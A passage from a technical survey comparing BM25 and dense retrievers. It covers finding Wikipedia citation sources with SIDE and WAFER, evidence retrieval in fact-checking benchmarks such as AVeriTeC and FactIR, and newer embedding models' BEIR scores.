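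The data for both retrievers is WAFER, a set of about 3.8 million citations from the English Wikipedia of August 2019, with the full text of the cited pages. Only about 250,000 of those pages are in Sphere. Petroni and colleagues found the rest in other Common Crawl snapshots and used them for training. They drew 4,568 test citations and a similar number for development from the 250,000, and kept all citations from an article in the same split, so no test article appears in the training data.

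The test avoids one uncertainty in the KILT results, since Sphere always contains the page that SIDE is supposed to find. But the test claims are not typical of Wikipedia, because they exclude any claim sourced to a book or to a web page outside Sphere.

### How often each retriever finds the cited page

The table shows the percentage of test claims whose cited page ranked first, in the top 100, or in the top 200. Each page takes the rank of its highest-ranked passage.

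| | First | First 100 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR trained earlier on several tasks | 6.57 | 31.22 | – |
| DPR trained on WAFER | 17.12 | 71.26 | 77.34 |
| BM25 without the query writer | 23.10 | 73.24 | – |
| BM25 with the query writer | 24.45 | 79.02 | 83.30 |
| 100 results each from the trained DPR and BM25 with the query writer | – | – | 85.07 |
| The same 200 results after reranking | 48.29 | 84.85 | – |

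The DPR model in the first row appears to be DPR-KILT, used unchanged. If so, a retriever trained on FEVER claims found the cited page less than half as often as one trained on real citations. Training on queries and documents like those in the test therefore raised the score for the first 100 results by 40 points, far more than any other change in the table.

The trained DPR still trails BM25, even without the query writer, when BM25 involves no training. BM25 leads by 6 points in first place and by 2 points in the first 100. With 4,568 claims, each of these percentages has a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, so the second lead is narrow. The query writer widens the lead in the first 100 to nearly 8 points but raises BM25's first-place score by only 1.4. It mostly adds pages to the list that BM25 would otherwise miss, and it doesn't explain why BM25 is ahead.

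The first-place result differs from the one on KILT, where a single passage from DPR-Web led to better answers than a single passage from BM25. One possible reason is that Wikipedia editors often write with the source open, so the sentences used as queries repeat its names, dates and phrases, much as SQuAD's questions repeat wording from their passages. How the vectors were stored may also matter, because SIDE used Sphere's search infrastructure and probably its compressed index.

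*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also points to an advantage for word matching when training is equal. It compared dense Lion models with sparse ones, which learn how much weight to give each word. A sparse model with 1 billion parameters had higher recall than a dense one with 8 billion and trailed it by only 0.01 in nDCG. The dense models did better on only two datasets, clinical trials and research papers. These are among the most specialised subjects in the benchmark, so rare terms don't always favour sparse retrieval.

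### What merging adds

SIDE takes 100 results each from BM25 and DPR, and its reranker orders the merged list. If that list contains everything in the two top-100 lists, the scores imply that both retrievers found the cited page for about 65% of claims, only BM25 did for 14%, only DPR for 6%, and neither for 15%.

The right comparison for the merged list is BM25's top 200 results, since the reranker then processes the same number. Merging gains 1.8 points over that baseline. The retrievers complement each other, but most of what DPR adds to BM25's first 100 results also appears in BM25's next 100.

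Systems that need one ranked list often use reciprocal-rank fusion. The version in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of claim checking, gives each passage the score

sum over the lists that contain it of 1 / (60 + r)

where r is the passage's rank in a list, counted from zero. It needs no tuned weight, unlike the hybrids of BM25 and DPR scores on Wikipedia, but it strongly favours agreement. A passage at the top of one list and missing from the other scores 1/60, or 0.0167. A passage in 40th place in both lists scores 2/99, or 0.0202. With lists of 40, then, any passage that both retrievers found outranks every passage that only one found. For the fifth of SIDE's claims where only one retriever finds the cited page, a short list made this way could easily leave the page out.

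### Why featured articles were harder

Wikipedia's editors have chosen about 0.09% of its articles as featured articles, which are examples of high quality. Petroni and colleagues kept these articles out of the training data and took 738 of the 4,568 test citations from them. Both retrievers did worse on those citations.

| | First: featured | First: other | First 200: featured | First 200: other |
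|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR trained on WAFER | 11.25 | 18.25 | 73.71 | 78.04 |
| BM25 with the query writer | 15.72 | 26.14 | 77.78 | 84.36 |
| 100 results from each | – | – | 81.84 | 85.69 |
| After reranking | 47.29 | 48.49 | – | – |

The first-place gap is 7.0 points for DPR and 10.4 for BM25. Petroni and colleagues offer two reasons for it. Featured articles tend to be about popular subjects, which many web pages cover, so there are more plausible alternatives to the cited page. Editors also revise these articles more often, so the wording becomes less like the source's. The second reason should hurt BM25 more than DPR, since dense retrievers are better at recognising paraphrases, and they take BM25's larger gap as confirmation.

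That evidence is weak, because BM25 also scored higher on other articles to begin with. Relative to those scores, DPR lost 38% and BM25 lost 40%. The results for the first 200 pages fit the explanation a little better, since DPR lost 4.3 points and BM25 lost 6.6. Merging also helps most on featured articles, where paraphrase should matter most. It beats 200 results from BM25 by 4.1 points on those articles, compared with 1.3 on the others.

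If rival pages are the main problem, some of the counted errors aren't real, because a page that supports the claim as well as the cited one is still marked wrong. Popular subjects have more such pages.

### The reranker

SIDE's reranker, which Petroni and colleagues call the verification engine, processes the claim together with one passage at a time and scores how well the passage supports the claim. Each page gets the score of its best passage. The reranker puts the cited page first for 48.3% of claims, twice as many as BM25. When the cited page is among the 200 candidates, the reranker puts it first for 57% of claims. It also nearly removes the gap between featured and other articles. Petroni and colleagues attribute this to comparing the two texts directly, which makes details such as quoted phrases easy to detect.

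Another reason may be that the reranker, which learned to score pages that Wikipedia cites above other retrieved pages, partly learned what a typical Wikipedia source looks like. An example in the paper makes this plausible. For the sentence about Golding and Fransen, the cited page, which reports that Golding stood down in favour of Fransen, scores 2.6. SIDE suggests a *Guardian* report on a court case, which scores 9.97 even though the extract in the paper doesn't mention the change of leader. Petroni and colleagues describe both scores as relatively low, a sign that SIDE had found too little evidence.

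They also tested whether the reranker could detect bad citations, using 730 that editors had tagged as failing verification and the 738 from featured articles. They ranked these by score and took the lowest-scoring ones until they had 15% of the tagged citations. About 90% of the citations taken were tagged, against roughly 50% for a random ranking. A much cruder method, counting the parts of the web address, also worked well, because many failed citations link to a general page such as a newspaper's home page.

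The reranker has remained in use without the retrievers. The GitHub user geohci modified a copy of the project's code, called *side*, removing the parts that build the Sphere indexes and keeping the verification engine to check live Wikipedia citations.

### When the cited page is the only right answer

WAFER trains the dense retriever on millions of examples with claims as queries and web pages as documents, both of which DPR's original training lacked. Unfamiliar queries or pages therefore can't explain BM25's lead. But the test measures how well a system finds the source an editor cited, and other pages may support the claim as well or better. Sphere also contains many copies of Wikipedia articles. A copy may repeat the claim word for word and rank above the cited page, although it isn't independent evidence. The paper doesn't mention removing these copies.

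Petroni and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to compare the two sources for the 2,016 test claims where SIDE's suggestion scored higher than Wikipedia's source. The workers saw one passage from each source without being told which was which, and each claim received five judgments. They preferred SIDE's source more than 60% of the time, and 70% of the time for the tenth of citations that the reranker rated least likely to support their claims.

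The workers often disagreed with each other, though. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.2 for the preferences and 0.11 for whether Wikipedia's source contained enough evidence. When the researchers re-examined 136 citations in which workers had found no evidence, they agreed with the workers in 41.3% of cases. In 30.2%, the page's text contained full evidence, either in one passage or spread over several. In a smaller study, 43 Wikipedia users could read the full pages for claims that the reranker had flagged. They chose SIDE's source in 26% of 106 judgments and the existing one in 16%.

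### How well Wikipedia's sources support its claims

If many cited pages don't support their claims, many of WAFER's labels are wrong in both training and testing. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) measured how well sources support the claims in 1,485 articles about people, using a collection of Wikipedia articles and scraped sources described in *MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025). GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, split sentences into single statements, picked up to three evidence sentences for each, and scored the support from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). On 160 statements that people had also judged, its scores agreed with the human judgments about as well as those judgments agreed with each other.

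In the first version of the study, from June 2025, the cited source did not support 26.5% of the statements in the body of the articles. The model checked only sentences whose source was openly accessible, so paywalled articles and printed books are not counted as failures. A citation elsewhere in the paragraph may support some of the 26.5%, because editors often place one citation at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it. For this reason, and because biographies may not be typical of Wikipedia's other articles, the figure is only a rough guide to how noisy WAFER's labels might be.

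The study also tested whether retrievers could find the evidence sentences when given the right source. This search covers one document at a time, so it is far smaller than SIDE's. In the first version of the paper, BM25 scored 61.7 in nDCG at 5 (multiplied by 100), well ahead of Stella, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 49.4. The published version reverses that order for an unknown reason, so the comparison is poor evidence for either method.

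Scores fell sharply as statements needed more sentences of evidence. In the first version, BM25 scored 75.8 when one sentence was enough, 59.7 when two were needed and 46.0 when three were needed. Rank1, a reranker that reasons in words before it judges a passage, raised these scores to 85.7, 71.9 and 58.1. A sentence may support a statement only in combination with another, so it can look barely relevant on its own. Indexing longer passages would not easily solve this, because the evidence sentences for a statement in the body were on average 8.7 sentences apart.

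## Claims checked against web pages

SIDE looked for pages to support sentences that Wikipedia editors had usually written from a source. Fact-checkers deal with claims by politicians, campaigners and social media users, who may have had no source. These claims are often longer than FEVER's, refer to a particular date, and may be partly true and partly false. Studies of such claims have reached different results on whether BM25 or dense retrieval finds the evidence better. The studies differ mainly in whether the dense model had trained on claims, how many pages it had to search, and whether a search engine had already selected those pages.

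### One claim and the pages collected for it

AVeriTeC, the main dataset of this kind, contains 5,783 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators reworded each claim to make sense on its own. They then wrote questions about it, answered them from web pages that predate the claim, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

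*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition built around the dataset. One example is US congressman Morgan Griffith's claim on November 2, 2020 that the USA "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The annotators found that emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labeled the claim as conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. A system that found only the first two figures would probably call the claim true.

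Google searches were too expensive for many teams, so the organisers collected a "knowledge store" of web pages for each claim. ChatGPT wrote search queries from the claim and from the annotators' questions and answers. Further queries changed the names, dates or events, to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages. The organisers kept every result on Google's first page that was online before the claim, and added the annotators' own sources. A store holds 955 documents on average, with about 5.8 million tokens, or about 58,000 passages of 100 tokens.

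The table illustrates what the two kinds of retriever would face in such a store. The first passage comes from the real evidence, and the other two are invented. Nobody ran a retriever on them.

| Passage | Words shared with the claim |
|---|---|
| After 3 years of decline, US CO2 emissions rose sharply last year. | emissions, years |
| Germany has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in recent years. | succeeded, reducing, greenhouse, emissions, years |
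| America released about an eighth less greenhouse gas in 2017 than in 2007. | greenhouse |

BM25 would rank the passage about Germany first because that passage repeats five of the claim's words. BM25 would match only two of them in the real evidence, and it does not connect "USA" with "US" or "America".

A retriever trained on questions, such as DPR, would probably match the country under any of its names and rank the passage about America higher. But because the claim is not a question, its vector would mostly reflect the topic of falling American emissions, which is closer to the passage that agrees with the claim than to the one that reports a rise. Neither method can identify the 2018 figure as important. One of the annotators' questions was whether emissions rose after 2017, which calls for that figure directly. Most teams in the competition therefore had a language model write questions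 about the claim and searched with those.

### Retrievers in the AVeriTeC competitions

Twenty-one teams entered in 2024. A verdict counted only if the system's evidence, given as questions and answers, shared enough wording with the annotators'. The table shows the top five teams and the organisers' baseline.

| Team | Retriever | Evidence score | Correct verdicts with adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
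| TUDA_MAI | dense | 0.34 | 63% |
| HUMANE | BM25, then dense reranking | 0.35 | 57% |
| CTU AIC | dense | 0.32 | 50% |
| Dunamu-ML | BM25 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Papelo | Google search | 0.30 | 48% |
| Baseline | BM25 | 0.20 | 11% |

The baseline's use of BM25 can't be the main reason for its low score, even though the winner used dense retrieval. Dunamu-ML also used BM25, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues rank its evidence as the best. Dunamu-ML searched with questions written by GPT-4, while the baseline searched with the claim itself and used much weaker language models. Dunamu-ML also wrote its own program to extract text from PDFs and YouTube videos, which may have mattered a good deal because many documents in the stores were empty. Papelo found that for 297 of 500 development claims, the organisers' program had failed to extract at least one of the annotators' pages correctly.

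The automatic evidence scores are unreliable. Participants rated a sample of the teams' evidence by hand, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the automatic scores (0.005 for ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence the teams' evidence covered). The small differences between the top teams' evidence scores therefore mean little.

HUMANE's system instead addresses the wording problem by having a language model write hypothetical fact-checking documents, which it adds to the query (*HerO at AVeriTeC*, 2024). This resembles GAR's answer-guessing method. For Griffith's claim, an invented fact-check might well mention a recent rise in emissions, which would give BM25 search terms missing from the claim.

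*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the next round. Systems had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. A language model now scored each system's evidence by counting how many of the facts in the annotators' evidence it covered. This score agreed better with human ratings (a correlation of 0.40), but the change means the results cannot be compared with those of 2024.

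| Team | Retriever | Evidence recall | Correct verdicts with adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | dense | 0.477 | 33.2% |
| HUMANE | dense | 0.430 | 27.1% |
| Yellow Flash | BM25, then dense | 0.410 | 25.3% |
| FZIGOT | dense, possibly with BM25 | 0.400 | 24.4% |
| EFC | BM25, then dense | 0.352 | 20.5% |
| Checkmate | BM25, then dense | 0.337 | 20.4% |
| Baseline | BM25, then dense | 0.336 | 20.2% |
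| OldJoe | BM25 and dense, merged | 0.388 | 15.2% |

Akhtar and colleagues call FZIGOT's retriever purely dense in one place and list BM25 among its components in another. The top two systems were clearly dense. In most of the systems described as hybrid, BM25 first cut the store down to a manageable number of sentences, and the dense model ranked what was left. The hybrids in DPR's tests merged two rankings instead. Filtering with BM25 first saves time, but the dense model can't recover a sentence that BM25 has dropped. Only OldJoe merged rankings of the whole store. It covered more of the evidence than the three weakest of the other hybrids but reached fewer correct verdicts.

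The competition results also don't isolate the effect of each system's retriever. CTU AIC ran the largest uncompressed language model that fitted the hardware and took 54 seconds per claim, compared with 7 for EFC. HUMANE kept the hypothetical documents but replaced BM25 with dense search (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). It also changed its language models, so its second place doesn't show what the new retriever contributed.

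In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine an image with text. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.5455 for the winner, HUMANE, and 0.1136 for a baseline that retrieves text with BM25. Again the teams changed far more than the retriever. The organisers collected 786,022 web addresses for the test claims through text searches, but obtained usable text from only 503,006. HUMANE fetched the pages again with software that controls a web browser, and gained 24.4% more text for checking the wording of claims.

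### The same claims with each retriever

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* provides the controlled comparison that the competitions lack. It tested BM25, a dense retriever and a hybrid on 100 AVeriTeC claims, with the same reranker, eight-passage limit and language model judge for all three. Each retriever searched all the pages collected for a claim, about 550,000 short passages.

The judge reached the right verdict for 38% of claims with BM25, 35% with dense retrieval and 36% with the hybrid. A second run of the hybrid scored 38%, so the three are indistinguishable. All three did worse than always answering "refuted", which would score 66%. Only 39 of the 99 claims with a cited page had all their cited pages in the collections, and the hybrid passed all of those pages to the judge for only six. With so little of the cited evidence available, the verdicts are almost no help in deciding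 which retriever is better.

The retrievers did differ on the same study's Wikipedia claims, for which the full evidence was certain to be in the collection of 20.8 million passages. The hybrid found complete evidence for 54 of 66 FEVER claims and 57 of 62 claims from FEVER 2.0, a set written to be harder. Dense retrieval alone did equally well, but BM25 alone found complete evidence for only 43 claims in each set. The dense model's advantage did not come from training on the same kind of claim, because its training data deliberately excluded FEVER.

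Even so, the share of correct verdicts on FEVER was 66% with BM25 and 62% with the hybrid. Verdict accuracy can therefore fail to reflect a large difference in retrieval. This is partly because the judge had all of Wikipedia to search, so for claims labelled "not enough information" it usually found something on the subject and wrongly marked the claim as supported or refuted.

### Models that had not trained on claims

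V and Setty (2025) measured retrieval directly in *FactIR*. Their 100 claims come from the 2021 to 2023 logs of Factiverse, a commercial fact-checking tool. The tool had gathered web pages through Google, Bing and other search engines. Professional fact-checkers and people with a background in journalism had marked which pages helped. For the claim "Keto diet can cure cancer", a page on the diet's general benefits did not count as helpful, but a study of its effect on cancer did, even if it disproved the claim. The collection has 90,047 documents, with about 14 judgments per claim. V and Setty ran released models on it without further training.

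| | nDCG at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.345 | 0.779 |
| DPR-Multi (QA) | 0.292 | 0.670 |
| TAS-B | 0.336 | 0.771 |
| Contriever | 0.346 | 0.760 |
| Snowflake-arctic-embed-s | 0.420 | 0.795 |
| BM25 and the best reranker | 0.368 | 0.779 |

DPR scores 15% below BM25, a smaller deficit than the 25% on FEVER's claims in BEIR. V and Setty suggest that real claims are too complex for a model trained mostly on short factual questions. But TAS-B and Contriever roughly match BM25, and neither had trained on claims. The newer Snowflake model beats BM25 by 22% and beats the best reranker applied to BM25's results. V and Setty credit its training, which grouped similar texts so that the model had to tell them apart, but they did not test this explanation.

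With only 100 claims, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The Stella model's score of only 0.098 looks like the result of a mistake in the set-up, because several AVeriTeC teams had chosen Stella models for their strong results elsewhere.

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) found that dense retrieval performed better. They tested four sets of medical claims. SciFact and PubMedQA were derived from research papers, while HealthFC came from the public's questions about everyday health and CoVERT from Twitter. For each claim, the system searched either 20.6 million research abstracts in PubMed or 6.6 million Wikipedia articles, selected the ten best sentences from the ten best documents, and used a model to judge whether they supported the claim.

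BEIR showed that dense retrieval transfers poorly to scientific text, and *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) also notes this. Vladika and Matthes avoided the problem by choosing BioSimCSE, a model adapted to biomedical text. They measured the verdicts, not the retrieved documents, with F1, which combines precision (the share of "supported" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of true claims that the system recognised). The last row of the table is calculated from the proportion of true claims in each set and is not from their paper.

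| F1 | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, BM25 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 79.5 |
| PubMed, dense | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| Wikipedia, dense | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Answering "supported" every time | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

Dense retrieval scores higher than BM25 in seven of the eight comparisons, and Vladika and Matthes conclude that it is generally superior. The last row weakens that conclusion, because a system that called every claim true without searching would beat all but one of the 16 scores. F1 on these sets favors systems that often answer "supported", and with PubMed the dense retriever led to more such verdicts on three of the four sets. On SciFact, precision was 73.7% with dense retrieval and 79.9% with BM25. The precision and recall figures imply that BM25 gave the right verdict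 on about 70% of the SciFact claims and dense retrieval on about 68%.

The individual examples are more informative than the averages, and they show the same strengths and weaknesses that DPR had on Wikipedia. For a claim about whether heat patches containing capsaicin help with neck pain, BM25 found a trial of capsaicin patches for neck pain, which showed no benefit, while the dense model found trials of capsaicin for a different kind of pain. For a claim about the protein TMEM27, the dense model returned a passage on TMEM2. It did better when the claim and the evidence used different wording, for example by connecting "tumor-suppressing effects" with "tumor suppressor defects".

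### Training on claims and evidence

A dense retriever that trails other methods can overtake them after training on claims. In *Improving Evidence Retrieval for Automated Explainable Fact-Checking*, Samarinas, Hsu and Lee (2021) trained a BERT-based retriever on claims paired with evidence for a fact-checking system called Quin+. The training set, Factual-NLI, combines FEVER's claims, 359,190 true statements made from question-answering datasets, and false statements generated by rules.

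Samarinas and colleagues then built a noisier version, Factual-NLI+. For each FEVER claim, they took the top 30 Bing results and kept passages that a language model classified as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim. These passages and wrong passages from MS MARCO added 418,650 passages to the 5 million from Wikipedia. The table shows recall in the first 5 and 100 results. The middle columns are for FEVER's claims with Bing passages added.

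| | FEVER, first 5 | FEVER, first 100 | With noise, first 5 | With noise, first 100 | Factual-NLI+, first 5 | Factual-NLI+, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.5 | 82.9 | 35.2 | 74.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| Dense | 65.5 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 75.2 | 59.7 | 78.5 |
| Hybrid | 71.7 | 91.1 | 54.9 | 86.1 | 61.3 | 87.9 |

The dense model finds more of the evidence than BM25 in its first five results, by 15 points on clean FEVER and 19 with the noise. BM25 catches up further down the list, and on clean FEVER it leads by 7 points in the first 100 results. In BEIR, by contrast, dense retrievers trained only on questions trailed BM25 on FEVER.

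The noise test favours the dense model, however. Samarinas and colleagues chose the Bing passages with the highest BM25 scores, which were the wrong passages most likely to mislead BM25. A fair test would have included some wrong passages that the dense model ranked high. Dense retrieval also improved verdicts less than it improved recall. With five passages and the same sentence selection method, the system's F1 was 52.8 with dense retrieval and 49.7 with BM25.

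#### Choosing the training passages for real claims

FEVER's short statements are still far from the claims fact-checkers handle. In *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Contriever on AVeriTeC itself to produce the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR). Bing searches the web using the claim and one of the annotators' questions, and CFR then ranks the roughly 500 resulting passages of 200 tokens.

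One claim is that President Trump's COVID-19 treatment, Regeneron's REGN-COV2, was developed using fetal tissue. One question about it is "How was REGN-COV2 developed?" Contriever's top passage reports that the drug was still in clinical trials and had reduced symptoms, which doesn't help settle the claim. CFR's top passage explains that Regeneron's scientists had selected antibodies from genetically modified mice and from humans. This passage never mentions fetal tissue, so a retriever that matched the claim's most distinctive words would not favor it.

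The answer-string rule can't label training passages here, because the answers are long and open-ended. Sriram and colleagues had BM25 pick ten web passages for each question, and up to five from the article that the annotators had cited, and then labelled them in two ways:

- GPT-4 judged whether each passage was relevant to answering the question.
- GPT-4 answered the question from each passage alone, and a model called LERC scored how closely that answer matched the annotators'. A score above 0.7 made the passage positive, and one below 0.3 made it negative.

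Many passages that LERC marked as negative were actually relevant, since such questions often have several good answers. CFR therefore trained on positives from both methods but used only GPT-4's negatives. The training set had 1,229 questions, with an average of 5.6 positives and 8.4 negatives. The table gives the results on 200 test examples from AVeriTeC.

| | Top passage relevant | Annotators' source in top 10 | Correct verdicts |
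|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Contriever | 54% | 50% | 54% |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 55% | 45% | 59% |
| Contriever trained on the annotators' sources | 51% | 56% | 53% |
| Contriever trained on GPT-4's judgments of web passages | 63% | 60% | 55% |
| CFR | 62% | 59% | 60% |

CFR raises verdict accuracy by six points over Contriever and the share of top passages that are relevant by eight. The model that Sriram and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's judgments of web passages gained nine points in relevance but just one in verdict accuracy.

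Training on the sources that human annotators had chosen did not help. Sriram and colleagues suggest that these sources are too hard to learn from. Average word overlap with the query was 0.11 for the best-matching passage from an annotator's source, compared with 0.25 for the top web passage. Some sources were about a person or thing that neither the claim nor the question names, and the annotator had made the connection by reasoning that the encoder can't reproduce. The labels are probably also incomplete, since annotators cited one article per question and every other passage counted as a negative, even if it was just as good. Qu and colleagues found the same problem in MS MARCO.

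GPT-4 judged relevance in the test with the same prompt that had produced the training labels, so CFR may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. CFR's six-point gain in verdict accuracy is a difference of 12 verdicts on 200 examples. Contriever trained only on MS MARCO's web questions came within one point of CFR's accuracy, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on training on claims. On FEVER's claims, with web pages in place of Wikipedia, CFR reached 63%, the MS MARCO model 61%, Contriever 58% and BM25 55%.

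#### Moving to another subject

Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, showed that the usual combination of retriever and reader loses accuracy when it is trained on labelled claims from one field and then checks claims from another. No public fact-checking dataset covered several topics, so they reorganised two existing ones into eight test scenarios.

They propose a separate repair for each component. For the retriever they use adversarial training. In general, this technique trains the encoder against a second network, which learns to identify a text's field from its vector. The encoder learns to produce vectors that make this harder, so they depend less on the vocabulary of the original field. The reader learns to give the same verdict whatever the order of the claim and the evidence documents. The repaired system held up better than the baselines, including models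 trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote for the new field.

### What the search engine has already done

In many of these tests, Google or Bing searched the web before BM25 or the dense model ran, which changes the retriever's task. On the open web, a retriever must first find pages about the right subject, and a rare name in the claim helps BM25 do that. In a collection gathered for a single claim, most pages are already about the subject, so the retriever has to pick out the few passages that show whether the claim is true.

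BM25's word weights also change with the collection. The table compares the weights of two words from Griffith's claim in a web corpus the size of Sphere and in a store of 58,000 passages. The weights come from the idf formula, with invented counts.

| | 906 million web passages | 58,000 passages collected for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "emissions" | in 1 million, weight 6.8 | in 20,000, weight 1.1 |
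| "succeeded" | in 2 million, weight 6.1 | in 300, weight 5.3 |

BM25 gives "emissions" slightly more weight than "succeeded" on the web, but in the store it gives "succeeded" about five times as much weight as "emissions", even though "succeeded" is unrelated to the subject. A dense model's scores don't shift this way. This effect could explain why BM25 did worse than every dense model in the CFR experiments, where each question had only about 500 passages, but nobody has tested it there.

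Prior selection by search engines can't explain all the disagreements. FactIR's pages also came from search engines, yet BM25 still beat DPR and matched Contriever. However, its 100 claims share one collection, so the words that identify a claim's subject remain fairly rare. Conversely, a recent dense model found more evidence than BM25 among 20.8 million Wikipedia passages that no search engine had filtered. A model's training data seems to matter more than the size of the collection.

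A search engine can also make a test too easy. Vladika and Matthes's system had an F1 of 82.7 on SciFact with text snippets from Google's results, and 82.8 with evidence marked by experts. SciFact's claims come from sentences in published papers, and Google could find the original sentence. In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, an error in handling dates let pages published after the claim, including fact-checks of it, into some of the collections of web pages for the last 1,215 test claims. The average score was 0.30 on those claims and 0.27 on the first 1,000.

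The opposite problem is evidence that the search engine never returns. Akhtar and colleagues compared ways of searching Google for the same 20 AVeriTeC claims:

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build a knowledge store | 19 of 20 |

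The last set includes queries based on the annotators' answers, which someone checking a new claim would not have. For 14 of the 20 claims, a system that searched Google with only the claim's words would miss some of the evidence, no matter which retriever then ranked the pages.

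## Embedding models trained on much broader data

DPR was trained on factual questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. Where it does worse than BM25, the cause could be that narrow training or a limit of dense retrieval itself. Newer embedding models help distinguish these explanations because they still turn each text into one vector and retrieve the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's, but are trained on far more text and many more kinds of query.

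### How the training changed

Contriever learned from unlabelled text, without any questions. *IR Models and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) explains that every document differs in some way from every other, so two pieces of one document can serve as a matching pair and pieces of other documents as negatives. The loss has the same form as DPR's. Most pieces of text are statements, so the encoder doesn't learn to expect a question as its query.

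*Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) lists top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions as 67.8% for Contriever, 62.9% for BM25, and 78.4% for DPR trained on that dataset's questions. On TriviaQA, Contriever scores 73.9% and BM25 76.4%. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced Contriever, reports that it was competitive with BM25 in recall at 100 on every BEIR dataset except TREC-COVID and Touché-2020, but behind BM25 in nDCG at 10. After further training on MS MARCO, Contriever had the highest nDCG at 10 of any single-vector retriever in the comparison.

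Google's GTR models enlarged the encoder but kept the vectors the same length. *ZeroGR* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes trained on the same data. The 335-million-parameter model averaged 48.0 on BEIR, and the 110-million-parameter model averaged 45.3.

Microsoft trained its E5 models on pairs of texts that already belong together on the web, such as a forum question and its answer, or a title and the text below it. These pairs are noisy but cover many subjects. A later version with 7 billion parameters, E5-Mistral, was also trained on queries that a large language model wrote for many different search tasks, whereas GenQ and GPL generate queries for a single collection.

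E5-Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding also accept an instruction before the query, for example to find documents that support or refute a claim. DPR receives only the query, with no description of what kind of text to retrieve. Omitting the instruction can reduce retrieval quality even for smaller models. In *The Fusion Tax*, two BGE models lost 0.06 in nDCG at 10 on Quora without it.

The best models of 2026 are used to train smaller ones. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which has 677 million parameters, was trained partly to imitate the vectors of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that, as of November 30, 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron family had state-of-the-art results on RTEB, a leaderboard for retrieval models. The family comes in versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

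### Scores against BM25

Sun and colleagues ran BM25 and ten dense models on the same 11 BEIR datasets. The table gives nDCG at 10, multiplied by 100, for BM25 and five of the models.

| | Parameters | SciFact | FEVER | TREC-COVID | Touché-2020 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 65.1 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 42.4 |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 110 million | 70.3 | 90.6 | 59.6 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
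| GTR-large | 335 million | 61.9 | 86.8 | 56.7 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
| E5-large | 335 million | 76.3 | 93.1 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| BGE-large | 335 million | 75.2 | 86.6 | 64.5 | 45.5 | 51.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 7 billion | 76.6 | 91.8 | 77.8 | 46.8 | 55.7 |

All five models beat BM25 on average. On FEVER, they beat it by at least 28 points, whereas DPR-Multi (QA) trailed BM25 by 25%. On Touché-2020, BM25 still beats every model in the table.

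The FEVER margin probably overstates the change. The test has only 1,019 queries, or about 93 per dataset, and Sun and colleagues say they did not test collections of more than a million documents. FEVER's full collection has 5.4 million, so they must have used a smaller one. BM25 scored 75.3 on FEVER in the original BEIR tests, 17 points higher than in this test.

*The Fusion Tax* reports scores for Qwen3-Embedding, and the paper's BM25 runs reproduce the published BEIR results. On TREC-COVID, Qwen3-Embedding scores 0.892, compared with 0.656 for BM25 and 0.332 for DPR-Multi (QA). On SciFact, it scores 0.699, compared with 0.665 for BM25 in BEIR and 0.318 for DPR. Training on broader data has therefore closed DPR's large gap to BM25 on scientific claims, but has given dense retrieval only a small lead.

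### Training data that overlaps with BEIR

These scores are only partly zero-shot. Sun and colleagues argue that many BEIR tasks overlap with the training data of modern embedding models, which gives those models an advantage. They give this as one reason their own system trails dense retrieval on BEIR, but they do not test it.

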